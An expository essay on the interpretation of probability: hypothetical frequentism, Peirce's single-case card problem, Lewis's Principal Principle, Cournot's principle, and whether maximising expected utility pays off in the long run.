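A frequentist has trouble interpreting "with probability 1" in the law of large numbers. On her definition, it has to mean roughly that if we repeated the whole infinite series infinitely many times, the share of series in which the frequency converges to p would itself have the limit 1. But the law guarantees this only with probability 1, so it could also fail to happen, and she now needs an infinite series of infinite series of infinite series. However far she goes, her definition still contains the word "probability". The law's assumptions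 raise the same problem, because trials are independent when the probability of one result doesn't depend on the others.

The law does show that hypothetical frequentism is internally consistent, as Hájek acknowledges. If we start with probabilities that are limiting frequencies and calculate what will happen in the long run, we get the same frequencies back. Steeger calls this a virtuous circle and is content with it. He points out that mathematicians kept doing arithmetic after Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. But someone who thinks probabilities are credences can accept the law too, so it gives no reason to prefer frequentism.

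### The limit without the infinite series

Steeger largely agrees with Hájek about infinite series of tosses, but he thinks frequentists never needed to believe in them. His argument uses the philosopher of physics John Norton's distinction between approximations and idealisations. An approximation is an inexact description of a real thing. An idealisation is a second, often imaginary, thing that resembles the real one in some important respect. A calculation that goes to infinity can give a good approximation without giving a usable idealisation.

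The example is a sphere of radius 1 that we stretch in one direction into a long, thin ellipsoid. Let a be the distance from its centre to either tip. Its volume is 4πa/3, and its surface area approaches π²a as a grows. The ratio of surface area to volume therefore approaches π²a ÷ (4πa/3) = 3π/4, which is about 2.36. This limit describes real ellipsoids well, since the ratio is already about 2.37 when the ellipsoid is ten times as long as it is wide.

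If we stretch a sphere of radius 1 along one axis, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4. Stretching it forever gives an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1, but we can't recover the ratio from that cylinder, because lengthening an ordinary cylinder gives the same shape. A cylinder of length L has a curved surface of area 2πL and a volume of πL, so its ratio approaches 2 as L grows. The infinite cylinder therefore has no single ratio of its own, and using 2 to describe a long ellipsoid would be wrong. The ratio 3π/4 is still a good description of long ellipsoids.

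Steeger treats a coin in the same way. The actual tosses correspond to the ellipsoid, the infinite sequence to the cylinder, and the number 1/2 to 3π/4. On his definition, the probability of heads is the limiting frequency of heads in a suitable infinite sequence, provided this limit matches the actual frequency to within a stated margin. The sequence only has to meet von Mises's first condition. Many different sequences have the limit 1/2, and it doesn't matter which we choose or what its tenth toss is. The reordering problem becomes a reason not to take the infinite sequence literally, because the actual tosses have the same frequency in any order.

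The margin of error we allow affects which probability we should use. In 2007 Diaconis and two colleagues argued, from the physics of coin tossing and from many trials, that a coin lands on the side it started on about 51% of the time. One half is still a good probability for this outcome if we allow a margin of 0.05, but not if we allow a margin below 0.01 and toss the coin about 250,000 times. Over that many tosses, chance alone would typically shift the share of same-side landings by only about 0.001, so the bias would be clear and we would need a new limit of 0.51.

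Steeger's view answers most of Hájek's arguments, but mainly because it requires less of probability. We partly choose the margin of error, and we have to pick one number within it by convention, since 0.5001 would describe the tosses as well as 0.5 does. Steeger doesn't try to explain why frequencies are stable or what makes a series random, and he acknowledges that his view won't satisfy frequentists who want a metaphysical account.

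For the coin with only one toss, Steeger suggests considering what would have happened in a large but finite number of tosses, which is much less bizarre than an infinite number. But Hájek's question about the tenth toss also applies to the ten-thousandth. In 10,000 tosses, a fair coin might have landed heads 5,000 times, or 5,100, or even every time. We can say only that the share of heads would probably have been close to a half.

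Hájek proposes a replacement for the infinite series, which he calls "hyper-hypothetical frequentism". It uses a branch of mathematics called nonstandard analysis, which adds new whole numbers that are larger than all the ordinary ones but obey the same rules of arithmetic. Suppose someone tosses the coin N times, where N is one of these new numbers. The probability of heads is then the number of heads divided by N, just as in a finite group.

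This definition doesn't use limits, so the frequency always exists, and rearranging the tosses leaves it unchanged. The possible frequencies are so finely spaced that every irrational probability is infinitely close to one of them. However, N tosses are even further from experience than an ordinary infinite series. There is still no fact about how they would have landed, and a fair coin could still land heads in all N of them. Hájek concludes that his own proposal fails too.

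### Confidence intervals

Statisticians also imagine repetition, but mostly to judge their methods rather than to define probability. The best-known example is the 95% confidence interval. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen voters whether they support a proposal, and 52% say yes. The usual formula gives an interval from about 48.9% to 55.1%. If many pollsters each took a new sample of 1,000 voters and applied the formula, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true level of support.

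Over many samples, about 95% of the intervals the formula produces would contain the true level of support. This doesn't establish a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 48.9% and 55.1%. The true figure doesn't vary from sample to sample, so this particular interval either contains it or doesn't.

How often a method succeeds can differ greatly from how confident we should be in a particular result. Suppose a thermometer's error is equally likely to be anything from half a degree too low to half a degree too high, and we take two readings and report the interval between them. Each reading has a 1/2 chance of being too low, so the two fall on opposite sides of the true temperature half the time, which makes this a 50% confidence interval. If the readings are 20.1 and 20.9 degrees, the true temperature must be between 20.4 and 20.6, because it is within half a degree of both, so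 our interval is certain to contain it. If the readings are 20.50 and 20.51, the true temperature could be anywhere from 20.01 to 21.00, so it is very unlikely to lie between them. In neither case should someone who has seen the readings be 50% confident in the interval.

To work out the probability that a particular interval contains the true value, we need to know how probable each possible value was before we saw the data. Bayesian statistics starts from these prior probabilities and uses the data to update them. Titelbaum (2024) suggests that frequentist methods dominated teaching and scientific journals for so long partly because many people thought only those methods put hypothesis testing on a "firm, objective footing", since Bayesian priors seemed to depend on the person who chose them.

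Many scientists seem to want the Bayesian answer anyway. In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, an online dialogue, one participant predicts that an ordinary scientist asked what a confidence interval is will probably describe its Bayesian equivalent. The other agrees that Bayesian results are more intuitive, but regrets that nobody can get them without assuming priors.

The two approaches can also work together. *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, a post on a statistics blog, repeats the statistician Donald Rubin's point that Bayesian statistics is a way of drawing conclusions from data and frequentist statistics is a way of evaluating those conclusions. A researcher can calculate an interval from a prior and data, then ask how often her intervals would contain the true value if she used the method repeatedly.

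This kind of repetition is much less mysterious than an endless series of tosses. A polling firm doesn't have to repeat the same poll forever, because it can check how many of its intervals on different questions contained the true figure. But the pollster's 95% comes from assuming that every voter had the same probability of being in the sample, so confidence intervals can't be used to define probability without already assuming it.

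Imagining repetitions also doesn't settle which events count as repetitions. In the comments on the blog post, a reader asked how a frequentist would find the probability that the next crewed flight around the moon will bring everyone home alive. Another commenter recommended fitting a statistical model to data on comparable events and applying it to this flight. The first reader suggested the early Apollo, Soyuz, Space Shuttle and SpaceX flights as possible comparable events, but thought that choosing them was at least as subjective as anything a Bayesian does.

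## What does a frequency tell someone who chooses once?

In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined probability as a frequency among inferences. Suppose we know that a card comes from a pack with 25 red cards and one black, and we infer that it is red. We could make this kind of inference any number of times, and its probability is the share of times the conclusion is true. Any one inference is either right or wrong, so Peirce concluded that probability has no meaning for a single case.

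In *The Doctrine of Chances*, Peirce described a choice that seems to count against his own view. Someone must draw one card from one of two packs. The first has 25 red cards and one black, and the second has 25 black cards and one red. A red card brings her eternal bliss and a black card eternal misery, so she will never face the choice again. Peirce thought it would be folly to deny that she should prefer the first pack.

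Expected utility theory gives the same answer for any finite utilities that rank bliss above misery, because the first pack's expected utility exceeds the second's by 24/26 × (U(bliss) − U(misery)). The case therefore depends entirely on what the 25/26 means and why it should matter to her.

The first pack could still turn out worse. If she drew a card from each pack, there would be a 1 in 676 chance of getting a black card from the first and a red card from the second. If she takes the first pack and draws the black card, it will be no comfort that other people usually draw red. She could say that she had acted reasonably, but according to Peirce this would only show that her reason was "absolutely worthless". If she draws a red card, he thinks she can regard it only as a happy accident. She can't say that she might have lost with the other pack, because Peirce held that no fact about a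 single case could make such a statement true.

*The Doctrine of Chances* raises a problem for anyone who uses probabilities, and *The short run* (1955) says philosophers had given it surprisingly little attention. Without a solution, we can't explain why knowing probabilities is useful or why we should consider them when we decide.

### Peirce's unlimited community

Peirce argued that a whole life differs from the single draw only in degree. Someone who takes many different risks over a lifetime might expect to do better overall by choosing the more probable success each time. But a lifetime contains only a finite number of risks, so the results may still fail to match the probabilities.

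Peirce didn't think immortality would help either, because he believed that every gambler who plays long enough must eventually be ruined. This is true of a fair game with fixed stakes against an opponent with unlimited money, but not of every game. Someone who starts with $10, bets $1 at a time at even odds and has a 60% chance of winning each bet has only about a 2% chance of ever losing everything. Peirce's point about mortal people doesn't depend on this mistake, since even someone who makes only favourable bets can lose overall in a finite life.

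He answered that to be logical, people must not limit their interests to their own fate. They must identify with a community that never ends and includes every being they could have any intellectual contact with. "Logic is rooted in the social principle," he wrote. He compared the logical person to a soldier who runs to scale a wall. The soldier knows that he will probably be shot, but he also knows that the fort will fall if the whole regiment charges, and he cares about the regiment. A person who cares equally about everyone who might draw from the packs likewise has a reason to favour the first pack, because in the long run 25 in 26 of those who draw from it will reach bliss.

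Peirce didn't require everyone to be a hero. A more selfish chooser can recognise that only the hero's reasoning is really logical, and copy the hero's choice.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam found this incredible. In *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, he says he would choose the better pack primarily to avoid everlasting woe himself. For readers uncomfortable with immortality, he suggests an easy death and a hard death instead. Altruism might be an additional reason, but someone who cares about nobody else has just as much reason to take the better pack.

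It is also unclear that altruism would help. Suppose 1,000 people face the choice and everyone but our chooser has already drawn, with 960 of the 999 reaching bliss. Her draw will determine only whether the total is 960 or 961. Caring about the total therefore gives her a reason to take the first pack only if she already has a reason to expect red from it on this one occasion, and finding such a reason was the original problem.

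A finite community can't guarantee a good result either. If 1,000 people all drew from the first pack, replacing the card each time, between 950 and 973 of them would probably reach bliss, but possibly none would. Peirce found the same defect in a finite life, which is why he insisted that the community have no limit. He admitted that we have no reason to think the human race will exist forever, and asked only that we hope for it. But even if we hope, humanity may die out after a finite number of draws, and then the certainty that was supposed to justify the choice never existed.

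Peirce's definition of probability uses only facts that an observer could in principle state, but his solution to the card case also requires the chooser to care about and hope for certain things. He listed interest in the community, recognition that this interest could become supreme, and hope for the community's survival as "indispensable requirements of logic".

### The steamer passenger

Peirce returned to the single case in a lecture, *MS 472 (1903)*. His example is a lady who is afraid to board a steamer. He says it is a good argument to tell her that only one passage in thousands seriously harms any passenger, so she ought not to hesitate. But he calls it "a serious error of logic" to tell her that the doctrine of chances, his name for probability theory, shows what it is wise to do in an individual case.

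These remarks are consistent if the argument depends on something that probability theory doesn't supply. The theory covers what happens in the long run, which by 1903 Peirce took to be endless. Someone who concludes that the lady should board also makes an inference from the record of many passages to this one. Peirce allowed that there may be grounds for this inference, but he thought attempts to derive it from the calculus of probabilities were worthless.

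In the same lecture, Peirce gives an early version of the reordering problem by rearranging the whole numbers to change the share divisible by 3.

In *Notes on the Doctrine of Chances*, written about a generation after the card case, Peirce rejected his original definition of probability as "manifestly wrong". He had repeatedly defined it as a ratio of actual occurrences, but nobody can say how many times a die will be thrown in the future, and he could dissolve it in nitric acid after the next throw. He now defined probability as the ratio that *would* result in an endless run. He still held that probability never refers directly to a single event and that no one whose supreme desire is his own well-being can be logical, so his answer to the card case stayed the same.

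### Refusing to answer

Von Mises excluded single cases from his theory. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he said its only aim was to describe mass phenomena and repetitive events. His best-known example, which Yap discusses in *Why Read "Probability, Statistics and Truth" by Richard von Mises Now*, is Mr. X, a forty-year-old in a group of insured men, of whom a fraction of 0.011 died in their forty-first year. Von Mises called it "utter nonsense" to say that Mr. X himself has a probability of 0.011 of dying in the next year. The number describes the group, and Mr. X, like Venn's John Smith, belongs to many groups.

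The 0.011 is enough for an insurer with thousands of similar policies, but it does not help Mr. X decide whether to buy one. Yap recommends teaching students that a statement such as "You have a 60% probability of developing diabetes in 5 years" describes a group of people, not the person who hears it.

In Peirce's case, von Mises could accept that red has a limiting frequency of 25/26 in a collective of draws from the first pack. But he would deny that the chooser's single draw therefore has a probability of 25/26. Hoppe quotes him as saying that the theory "can never lead to a definite statement concerning a single event".

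This keeps von Mises's account entirely third-personal, since he requires nothing of anyone's beliefs or interests. But it also means he cannot use his theory to support or criticise the preference for the first pack. He could say that science should not advise people about unique choices. It would still be odd if someone who knew exactly what was in both packs had no better basis for choosing than someone who knew nothing about them.

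### A chance for this one draw

Other philosophers assign a probability to the single draw itself. In the 1950s Karl Popper proposed that probabilities are propensities, which are tendencies of a physical arrangement to produce certain outcomes. The arrangement here includes the pack, the shuffle and the way the chooser picks a card. It can have a propensity of 25/26 to produce a red card even if someone burns the pack after one draw.

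The difficulty is explaining what a propensity of 25/26 is a tendency to do. Rosenthal, in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, finds two answers in Popper's work. The first is that it is a tendency to produce red in about 25 out of 26 cases if the draw is repeated very often. Rosenthal objects that this holds only if we add another "probably", a difficulty that hypothetical frequentists also face. This answer also relies on a long run of draws, which the chooser will never see.

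The other answer is that the propensity is a tendency of this particular draw to come out red. This finally concerns her own case, and it is a third-person claim because the tendency would exist whatever anyone believed. But the tendency is mysterious, since no one will ever observe more than one card. And even if it is strong, she still needs a rule connecting chances to beliefs before she can conclude that she should be confident of the result.

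The philosopher David Lewis supplied one. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), calls it the Principal Principle:

C(A | X and E) = x

Here C is any reasonable initial credence function, meaning the credences a reasonable person might have before getting any evidence. A is a claim, such as "the card will be red". X is the claim that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and E is any other evidence that is compatible with X and "admissible" at that time. The left-hand side is a reasonable person's initial credence in A, supposing that X and E are both true. So someone who knows that the chance of red is 25/26 and has no inadmissible evidence should have a credence of 25/26 in red.

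Lewis explains admissible evidence with a coin. Suppose you are certain that the chance of heads at noon is 50%, although the coin has landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. Your credence in heads should still be 50%, because the earlier tosses are relevant only as evidence about the chance, and you are already certain of that. (Lewis grants that such certainty may be unreasonable.) But if a reliable witness tells you after the toss that the coin landed heads, your credence should be close to 100%. The witness's report is inadmissible because it bears directly on the result.

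The principle also applies when you are uncertain about the chance. If your credence is 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%, then your credence in heads should be 0.27 × 50% + 0.22 × 35% + 0.51 × 80% = 62%.

Applying this to the packs takes some care, because on Lewis's view chances change with time. He imagines someone who explores a labyrinth by tossing a coin at each branch. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42% when she enters at 11:00, 26% at 11:30 after some bad turns, and 100% from 11:49, when she gets there. If our chooser takes the top card of a pack that someone has already shuffled, the card's colour is already settled, so its chance of being red is now 1 or 0, and she doesn't know which. She can instead use the chance of red before the shuffle, provided the shuffle was genuinely chancy and she has learned nothing about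 its result. A device that picked the card by radioactive decay at the moment of the draw would avoid this problem.

Lewis, like Hájek, thought chances and frequencies can differ, so he did not mean frequencies by "chance". A frequentist might still borrow his Principal Principle and match her credence to a known frequency. *From Chance to Credence* accepts that knowing that about half of all coin tosses land heads is relevant to the next toss, but argues that this doesn't yield the full principle. Some chance events may have no duplicates to count, and a credence based on a frequency is less stable when other evidence comes in.

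For example, suppose the chooser knows that exactly 25 of 26 draws in a series are red, and that hers is the last. If she learns that the other 25 were all red, she should be certain that hers is black. If she knows instead that each draw independently has a 25/26 chance of being red, the earlier results shouldn't affect her credence.

The Principal Principle implies that the chooser should have a credence of 25/26 in red from the first pack and 1/26 from the second. She can then calculate expected utilities and take the first pack. But the principle is explicitly a norm of belief. Lewis applies it to "reasonable" credence functions and says he can't analyse what makes them reasonable. An observer might discover the chance of red, but he could not discover by the same means that anyone ought to match her credence to it. Tosh's argument from exact duplicates also relies on a norm, because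 it assumes that people who can't tell which duplicate they are should divide their confidence equally among the possibilities.

### Treating the improbable as impossible

An older proposal connects probabilities to single events without using degrees of belief. According to Cournot's principle, an event of very small probability will not happen. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, trace the principle to Jacob Bernoulli's work of 1713. They write that Augustin Cournot, in 1843, was apparently the first to say that probability theory gets its empirical meaning only through this principle. The French mathematician Paul Lévy later called it probability's only bridge to reality.

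The principle needs a restriction, because very improbable things happen constantly. Anyone who shuffles 26 distinct cards produces an order that had a probability of about 1 in 4 × 10²⁶. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) therefore applies the principle only to an event that someone specifies before the trial. We also can't specify too many such events. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, we can be practically certain that any given ticket will lose, but not that all of them will. Kolmogorov gave a similar warning in his 1933 book on the axioms of probability, as Vovk (2026) explains in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*.

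How small a probability must be before it can be neglected is partly a matter of judgement. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon regarded an event as morally certain, or certain enough for practical purposes, if its probability was 9,999 in 10,000, which leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance that it won't happen. The mathematician Émile Borel thought people could neglect a probability of one in a million on a human scale. The chance of drawing the black card from the first pack is 1 in 26, nearly 400 times Buffon's threshold and nearly 40,000 times Borel's. Cournot's principle therefore does not apply to the chooser's draw from either pack.

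The principle would apply if she drew several times from the first pack, returning the card after each draw, and suffered misery only if every card was black. The probability of three black cards in a row is 1 in 17,576, small enough for Buffon, and the probability of five is less than 1 in 11 million, small enough for Borel. By combining the principle with the law of large numbers, we can also be practically certain that the share of red cards in a long enough series of draws will be close to 25/26. Middling probabilities thus acquire a practical meaning through repetition, but Peirce's chooser draws only once.

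Whether Cournot's principle is third-personal depends on the version. Shafer and Vovk distinguish a strong form from a weak one. The strong form is that an event of tiny probability picked out in advance will not happen in a single trial, and the weak form is that such events happen very rarely in repeated trials. The weak form is a claim about frequencies, and we can't apply it to one trial without assuming that this trial is like most others. The strong form does apply to one trial, but it is false as a universal claim about the world, since each lottery ticket is very unlikely to win and yet somebody's ticket does. Kolmogorov wrote that one can be "practically certain" that the event will not occur, which is most naturally read as a rule about what people may believe or rely on. More recently, Shafer has explicitly stated the principle as permission to predict that a forecaster who has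 withstood certain betting tests will withstand a similar one.

### Good policies and single acts

The remaining approach evaluates the chooser's policy instead of her act. If everyone who faced such a choice took the first pack, more of them would reach bliss than if they all took the second, so she should follow the policy of taking the first.

Höltgen makes this exact for a finite number of choices. Suppose 26 people each face the two packs, and the predictions of 25/26 and 1/26 are calibrated for them. Exactly 25 will reach bliss if they all take the first pack, and exactly one will if they all take the second. More generally, he proves that if the predictions for two policies are calibrated on every set of events with the same utility, the policy with the higher total expected utility will also produce the higher total utility. This is a third-person result, and unlike Peirce's solution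 it doesn't require an endless community. It assumes that the predictions are calibrated, but doesn't show that they will be.

For one draw, however, the predicted number of red cards is 25/26 and the actual number will be 0 or 1, so the two can't be equal. The chooser could group her draw with the other decisions in her life, but calibration matters only among events that she values equally, and none of her other decisions has eternal bliss at stake.

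The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey also preferred to judge policies, which he called habits. In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, he judges a habit of forming beliefs by how close the degree of belief it produces is to the proportion of cases in which the habit leads to truth. He then praises or blames a particular opinion according to the habit behind it. On this view, a chooser who is 25/26 confident of red from the first pack has a good habit, even if she draws the black card. Ramsey acknowledged that he based this part of the paper almost entirely on Peirce.

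This lets an observer rate people's habits without asking how the chooser feels, although he has to decide that closeness to the frequency makes a habit good. But the chooser can agree that the habit is excellent and still ask why she should follow it now, when she has only one card to draw and her choice has no effect on anyone else's. Moralists face a similar question about useful rules. If promise-keeping matters only because it generally has good results, it is unclear why someone should keep a promise when she has no other reason to. We could answer that the chooser is probably one of the 25 people the policy helps, not the one it harms. That is a judgement about her own case, and it needs a norm of belief such as Lewis's.

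A dying patient has as much reason as anyone to choose the treatment that is more likely to work. Putnam uses this to challenge accounts that rely on policies or long runs alone. If a person's only reason to act on probabilities were her future rate of success, that reason should weaken sharply as she approached death and had fewer choices left.

Putnam also rejects the reply that it is simply reasonable to expect what is probable, because "reasonable" here seems to be another word for "probable". He concludes that we have a primitive obligation to be reasonable, which we can't reduce to expectations about the long run or to concern for others. When asked why he would expect the probable outcome in an unrepeatable case, he borrows a phrase from Wittgenstein, "This is where my spade is turned." He allows that later criticism could change what we take as bedrock.

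## Does maximising expected utility pay in the long run?

Putnam could give no further reason for expecting the probable outcome. Many defenders of expected utility appeal to results instead. According to the long-run argument, someone who always chooses the option with the highest expected utility will probably get more actual utility over many choices than she would by following any other rule.

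The simplest long-run argument is about one choice repeated many times. The mathematician William Feller gave such an argument in 1968, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a bet that costs £0.40 and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads, so the expected gain is 10p. Someone who buys the bet 100 times loses money only if she gets fewer than 40 heads, which has a probability of about 1.8%. If she buys it 1,000 times, the probability of a loss is less than one in a billion. So if each penny is worth the same to her, she can be almost certain that buying every time will leave her better off than declining every time.

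The convergence can be much slower when success is rare. In *On expected utility, part 1*, Joe Carlsmith considers a choice with the same numbers as the donor's, between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If someone faces this choice n times, with independent chances, and n is under 1,000, a single success puts the gamble ahead of the certain option. The probability that the gamble is ahead after n rounds is therefore 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

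| Rounds | Lives saved by the safe option | Expected lives saved by the gamble | Probability that the gamble is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 500 | 5,000 | 0.99 |

At the 69th round, the gamble becomes more likely than not to be ahead. The average number of lives it saves per round takes longer to settle. Even after 500 rounds, there is only about an even chance that this average is between eight and twelve.

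Carlsmith points out that repeating the gamble doesn't help if all the rounds fail together. Suppose the gamble succeeds only if seven particular digits of pi are all odd. Someone who hasn't looked them up should give this a probability of about 0.8%. If every round depends on the same seven digits and one of them is even, she can take the gamble forever without saving anyone.

### Many different choices

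People rarely face the same choice hundreds of times. They choose a career or a spouse a few times at most, and the options differ each time. In a 2018 blog post, *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, Wolfgang Schwarz complains that the only version of the argument he has found in the literature is the "silly one" about endless repetitions of one decision. He adds that a result about the infinite limit gives no reason to maximise expected utility throughout rather than *minimise* it for the first 10¹⁰⁰ decisions and maximise it from then on, because both strategies have the same average utility in the limit.

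Schwarz's own version covers a finite series of decisions that may all be different. He treats the utility that a strategy yields in each decision as a random quantity and adds them up. If the decisions are independent, the expected total is the sum of the expected utilities, and the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation, which measures spread) is the sum of the variances.

Suppose that someone who maximises expected utility has an expected advantage of 1 unit per decision over someone who follows another rule, with a standard deviation of 5. In any one decision, luck matters far more than the maximiser's better rule. Over 100 decisions, the expected advantage is 100 units and the standard deviation is only 50, because it grows with the square root of the number of decisions. Over 400 decisions, the figures are 400 and 100. Under certain conditions, given by the central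 limit theorem, the total advantage roughly follows a bell curve. The probability that the maximiser is behind is then about 2.3% after 100 decisions and 0.003% after 400. The decisions can involve holidays, investments and medical treatments, so long as we can measure the results on one scale of utility.

This version has three main assumptions:

- What happens in one decision is independent of what happens in the others.
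- Her earlier choices don't affect which decisions she faces later.
- No single decision has stakes so large that it settles the total almost by itself.

Schwarz thinks that the first two can probably be weakened, though he doesn't work out how far.

Like Höltgen's result about policies, the argument needs probabilities that are at least roughly calibrated. Suppose someone believes a coin is fair when it lands heads 30% of the time. She will keep buying the £0.40 bet and lose an average of about 10p per bet. By her own calculation she will probably come out ahead, but an observer who has counted many tosses will expect her to lose.

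### When winnings become the next stake

Schwarz gives a case in which earlier choices do affect later ones. Someone starts with £1 and may repeatedly bet everything she has on a fair coin. On heads she gets back three times her stake, and on tails she loses it all. Her utility equals her wealth in pounds. Each bet multiplies her expected wealth by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so she maximises expected utility by accepting every time.

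After ten tosses, her expected wealth is 1.5¹⁰, or about £58. But she has money only if all ten tosses landed heads, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024, and in that case she has £59,049. Each further toss multiplies her expected wealth by 1.5 and halves the chance that she has anything.

A similar example in Schwarz's textbook shows what goes wrong. A start-up has a 20% chance of paying back ten times an investment and an 80% chance of paying back nothing. An investor who puts everything she has into one such company after another will almost certainly be bankrupt after ten rounds. Now suppose she instead receives a new £100,000 every year, invests it in one start-up, and sets any returns aside. Keeping the money in the bank would give her £1 million after ten years. Investing in start-ups does at least as well if at least one of the ten succeeds, which has a probability of about 89%.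 The odds are the same in both cases, but in the second a failure doesn't reduce her next stake. Someone who bets everything each time could also protect herself by staking only part of her money, and a formula gives the fraction that makes wealth grow fastest.

Compounding can defeat the long-run argument even when no one goes bankrupt. Suppose an investment is equally likely to double or halve each year. Over 100 years, the typical result is 50 doublings and 50 halvings, which leaves the investor where she started. But her expected wealth is 1.25¹⁰⁰ times her original stake, or nearly five billion times. Most of this expected wealth comes from histories with around 80 doublings, and the probability of 80 or more is less than one in a billion.

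Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, prove a general result of this kind for someone who decides at the start how to invest for a very long time, such as a young person choosing a pension fund. The law of large numbers makes it nearly certain that the share of good years will be close to its expected value. But for most utility functions, some other share accounts for almost all of the expected utility. They find this share by weighing how much each share of good years would add to growth against how quickly it becomes improbable as time passes. The share is unusually high for mildly risk-averse investors and unusually low for strongly risk-averse ones. Only an investor whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth should plan for the typical share.

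Eden and colleagues don't say whether people ought to let such improbable histories decide their investments. Either way, their finding raises a difficulty for the long-run argument for maximising expected utility, which relies on the typical outcome being nearly certain. When returns compound for long enough, most people who maximise expected utility will be planning for something that almost certainly won't happen.

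### Averages and totals

Schwarz originally concluded that the total utility is likely to approach the sum of the expected utilities. Alexander Pruss objected in the comments that this is false even in ordinary cases. If someone wins or loses 1 unit on each toss of a fair coin, only her *average* per toss settles near 0, just as only the proportion of heads settles in Venn's account. Her total tends to drift further from 0, and Pruss pointed out that she has reason to care about the total, not the average.

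This doesn't ruin the argument for the £0.40 bet. Over 100 bets, the expected gain is £10 with a standard deviation of £5, and over 10,000 bets it is £1,000 with a standard deviation of £50. Her total will tend to be further from its expected value after 10,000 bets, but she is much less likely to have lost money. Schwarz similarly replied that the total is still likely to be close to the expected total, and that exact convergence in the limit matters little to people with finite lives.

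Pruss also describes an endless series of independent bets in which the average payoff converges to the average expected payoff, but the total loss grows without limit. In *The Law of Large Numbers and infinite run payoffs* (2022), bet number n has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of paying 2ⁿ/n units and otherwise loses 1/(2n) units. The tenth bet, for example, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of paying 102.4 units and otherwise loses 0.05. Every bet has a positive expected payoff, but the chances of winning shrink so fast that, with probability 1, someone who accepts them all will win only a finite number of times. After her last win she loses a little on every bet, and because the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/8 + … grows without limit, so do her losses. Her average payoff and the average expected payoff both approach 0, as the law of large numbers requires.

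An earlier post by Pruss, also called *Expected Utility Maximization*, gives a version without an infinite series. On day n, someone can give up half a unit for a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of winning 2ⁿ units. Suppose 100 days have passed and 100 remain. Playing on every remaining day has an expected gain of 50 units, but the probability of winning even once is less than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and if she never wins, she loses 50 units. Pruss thinks it is quite reasonable to refuse.

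Schwarz could answer that these bets break his conditions, since each prize in the daily game is bigger than all the earlier prizes put together. But Pruss asked him why long-run results should count as a reason. Suppose a policy is irrational if, with probability 1, it eventually falls behind another policy and stays behind. Then maximising expected utility is irrational in Pruss's cases. If that principle is false, it is unclear why favourable long-run results in ordinary cases are a reason to maximise expected utility there. Schwarz had no firm view, and wrote that perhaps "one shouldn't always maximize expected utility".

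Another commenter on Pruss's blog preferred to ignore infinite series and consider someone's likely position when the game ends. This avoids the dilemma and preserves the argument for the £0.40 bet, since 1,000 purchases will almost certainly make money. But the argument then supports maximising expected utility only in series where doing so is likely to leave the person better off by the end.

### Can risk aversion survive the long run?

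Risk-averse people often choose a safer option with a lower expected payoff. They can still be maximising expected utility if each extra dollar or life adds less utility than the one before. Some philosophers think that a long series of choices gives even risk-averse people a reason to maximise the expected number of dollars or lives.

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such bets. A single bet has an expected gain of $50, while 100 bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 0.04% chance of an overall loss. Samuelson proved that these seemingly sensible preferences are impossible for someone who maximises expected utility and would turn down the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series.

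Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, allows them. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. Ordinary expected utility uses the probability itself as the weight. A cautious person might use its square, which is smaller. If the colleague does this and his utility is measured in dollars, one bet is worth −100 + (1/2)² × 300 = −$25 to him, so he refuses it. Two bets together are worth −$12.50, three are worth about $9.40, and a hundred are worth roughly $4,150.

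Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, argues that this success undermines Buchak's theory. The colleague also takes risks when he chooses how to travel to work, where to eat and how to invest, and according to the theory the value of each gamble depends on the others he takes. If he considers all these choices together, he should usually accept small gambles with a positive expected utility, just as an ordinary expected utility maximiser would. If he may consider as few choices as he likes, the theory gives him little guidance. For example, Thoma describes someone who can take a reliable bicycle or a risky train to work, with the same utilities as in Samuelson's bet. Under the theory, she should cycle if she plans two journeys at a time, but take the train if she plans three.

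Zhao (2021), in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, makes a similar argument about moral choices. A disease has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving them all and a 50% chance of saving no one, while another is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the safe response. But over 100 independent outbreaks, always choosing the risky response has only about a 1.8% chance of saving fewer lives in total than always choosing the safe one.

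Zhao doesn't think this figure is enough, because a risk-averse person may give that 1.8% chance more weight than its probability. He relies instead on a theorem by the economist Stephen Ross. Suppose someone is offered a series of independent gambles, each with a positive expected value and none large enough to outweigh the rest. If the series is long enough, she will prefer accepting them all to accepting none, unless her utility falls at least exponentially as her losses grow. Zhao calls such people extraordinarily risk-averse. In one of his examples, such a person would rather lose $5 for certain than take a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10.

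A preference about the whole series doesn't determine what someone should do today. Suppose Samuelson's colleague is offered the bet once a day for 100 days. On the last day only one bet is left, so he will refuse it. He knows this on the 99th day, so he is again deciding about a single bet and refuses that too. By the same reasoning he refuses all 100, although he would have accepted them as a package. Philosophers call this sophisticated choice. Thoma and Zhao both base their arguments on resolute choice, which means picking the best plan for the whole series at the start and sticking to it. Zhao argues that someone who abandons the plan each day ends up with a series of choices that she herself thinks is worse.

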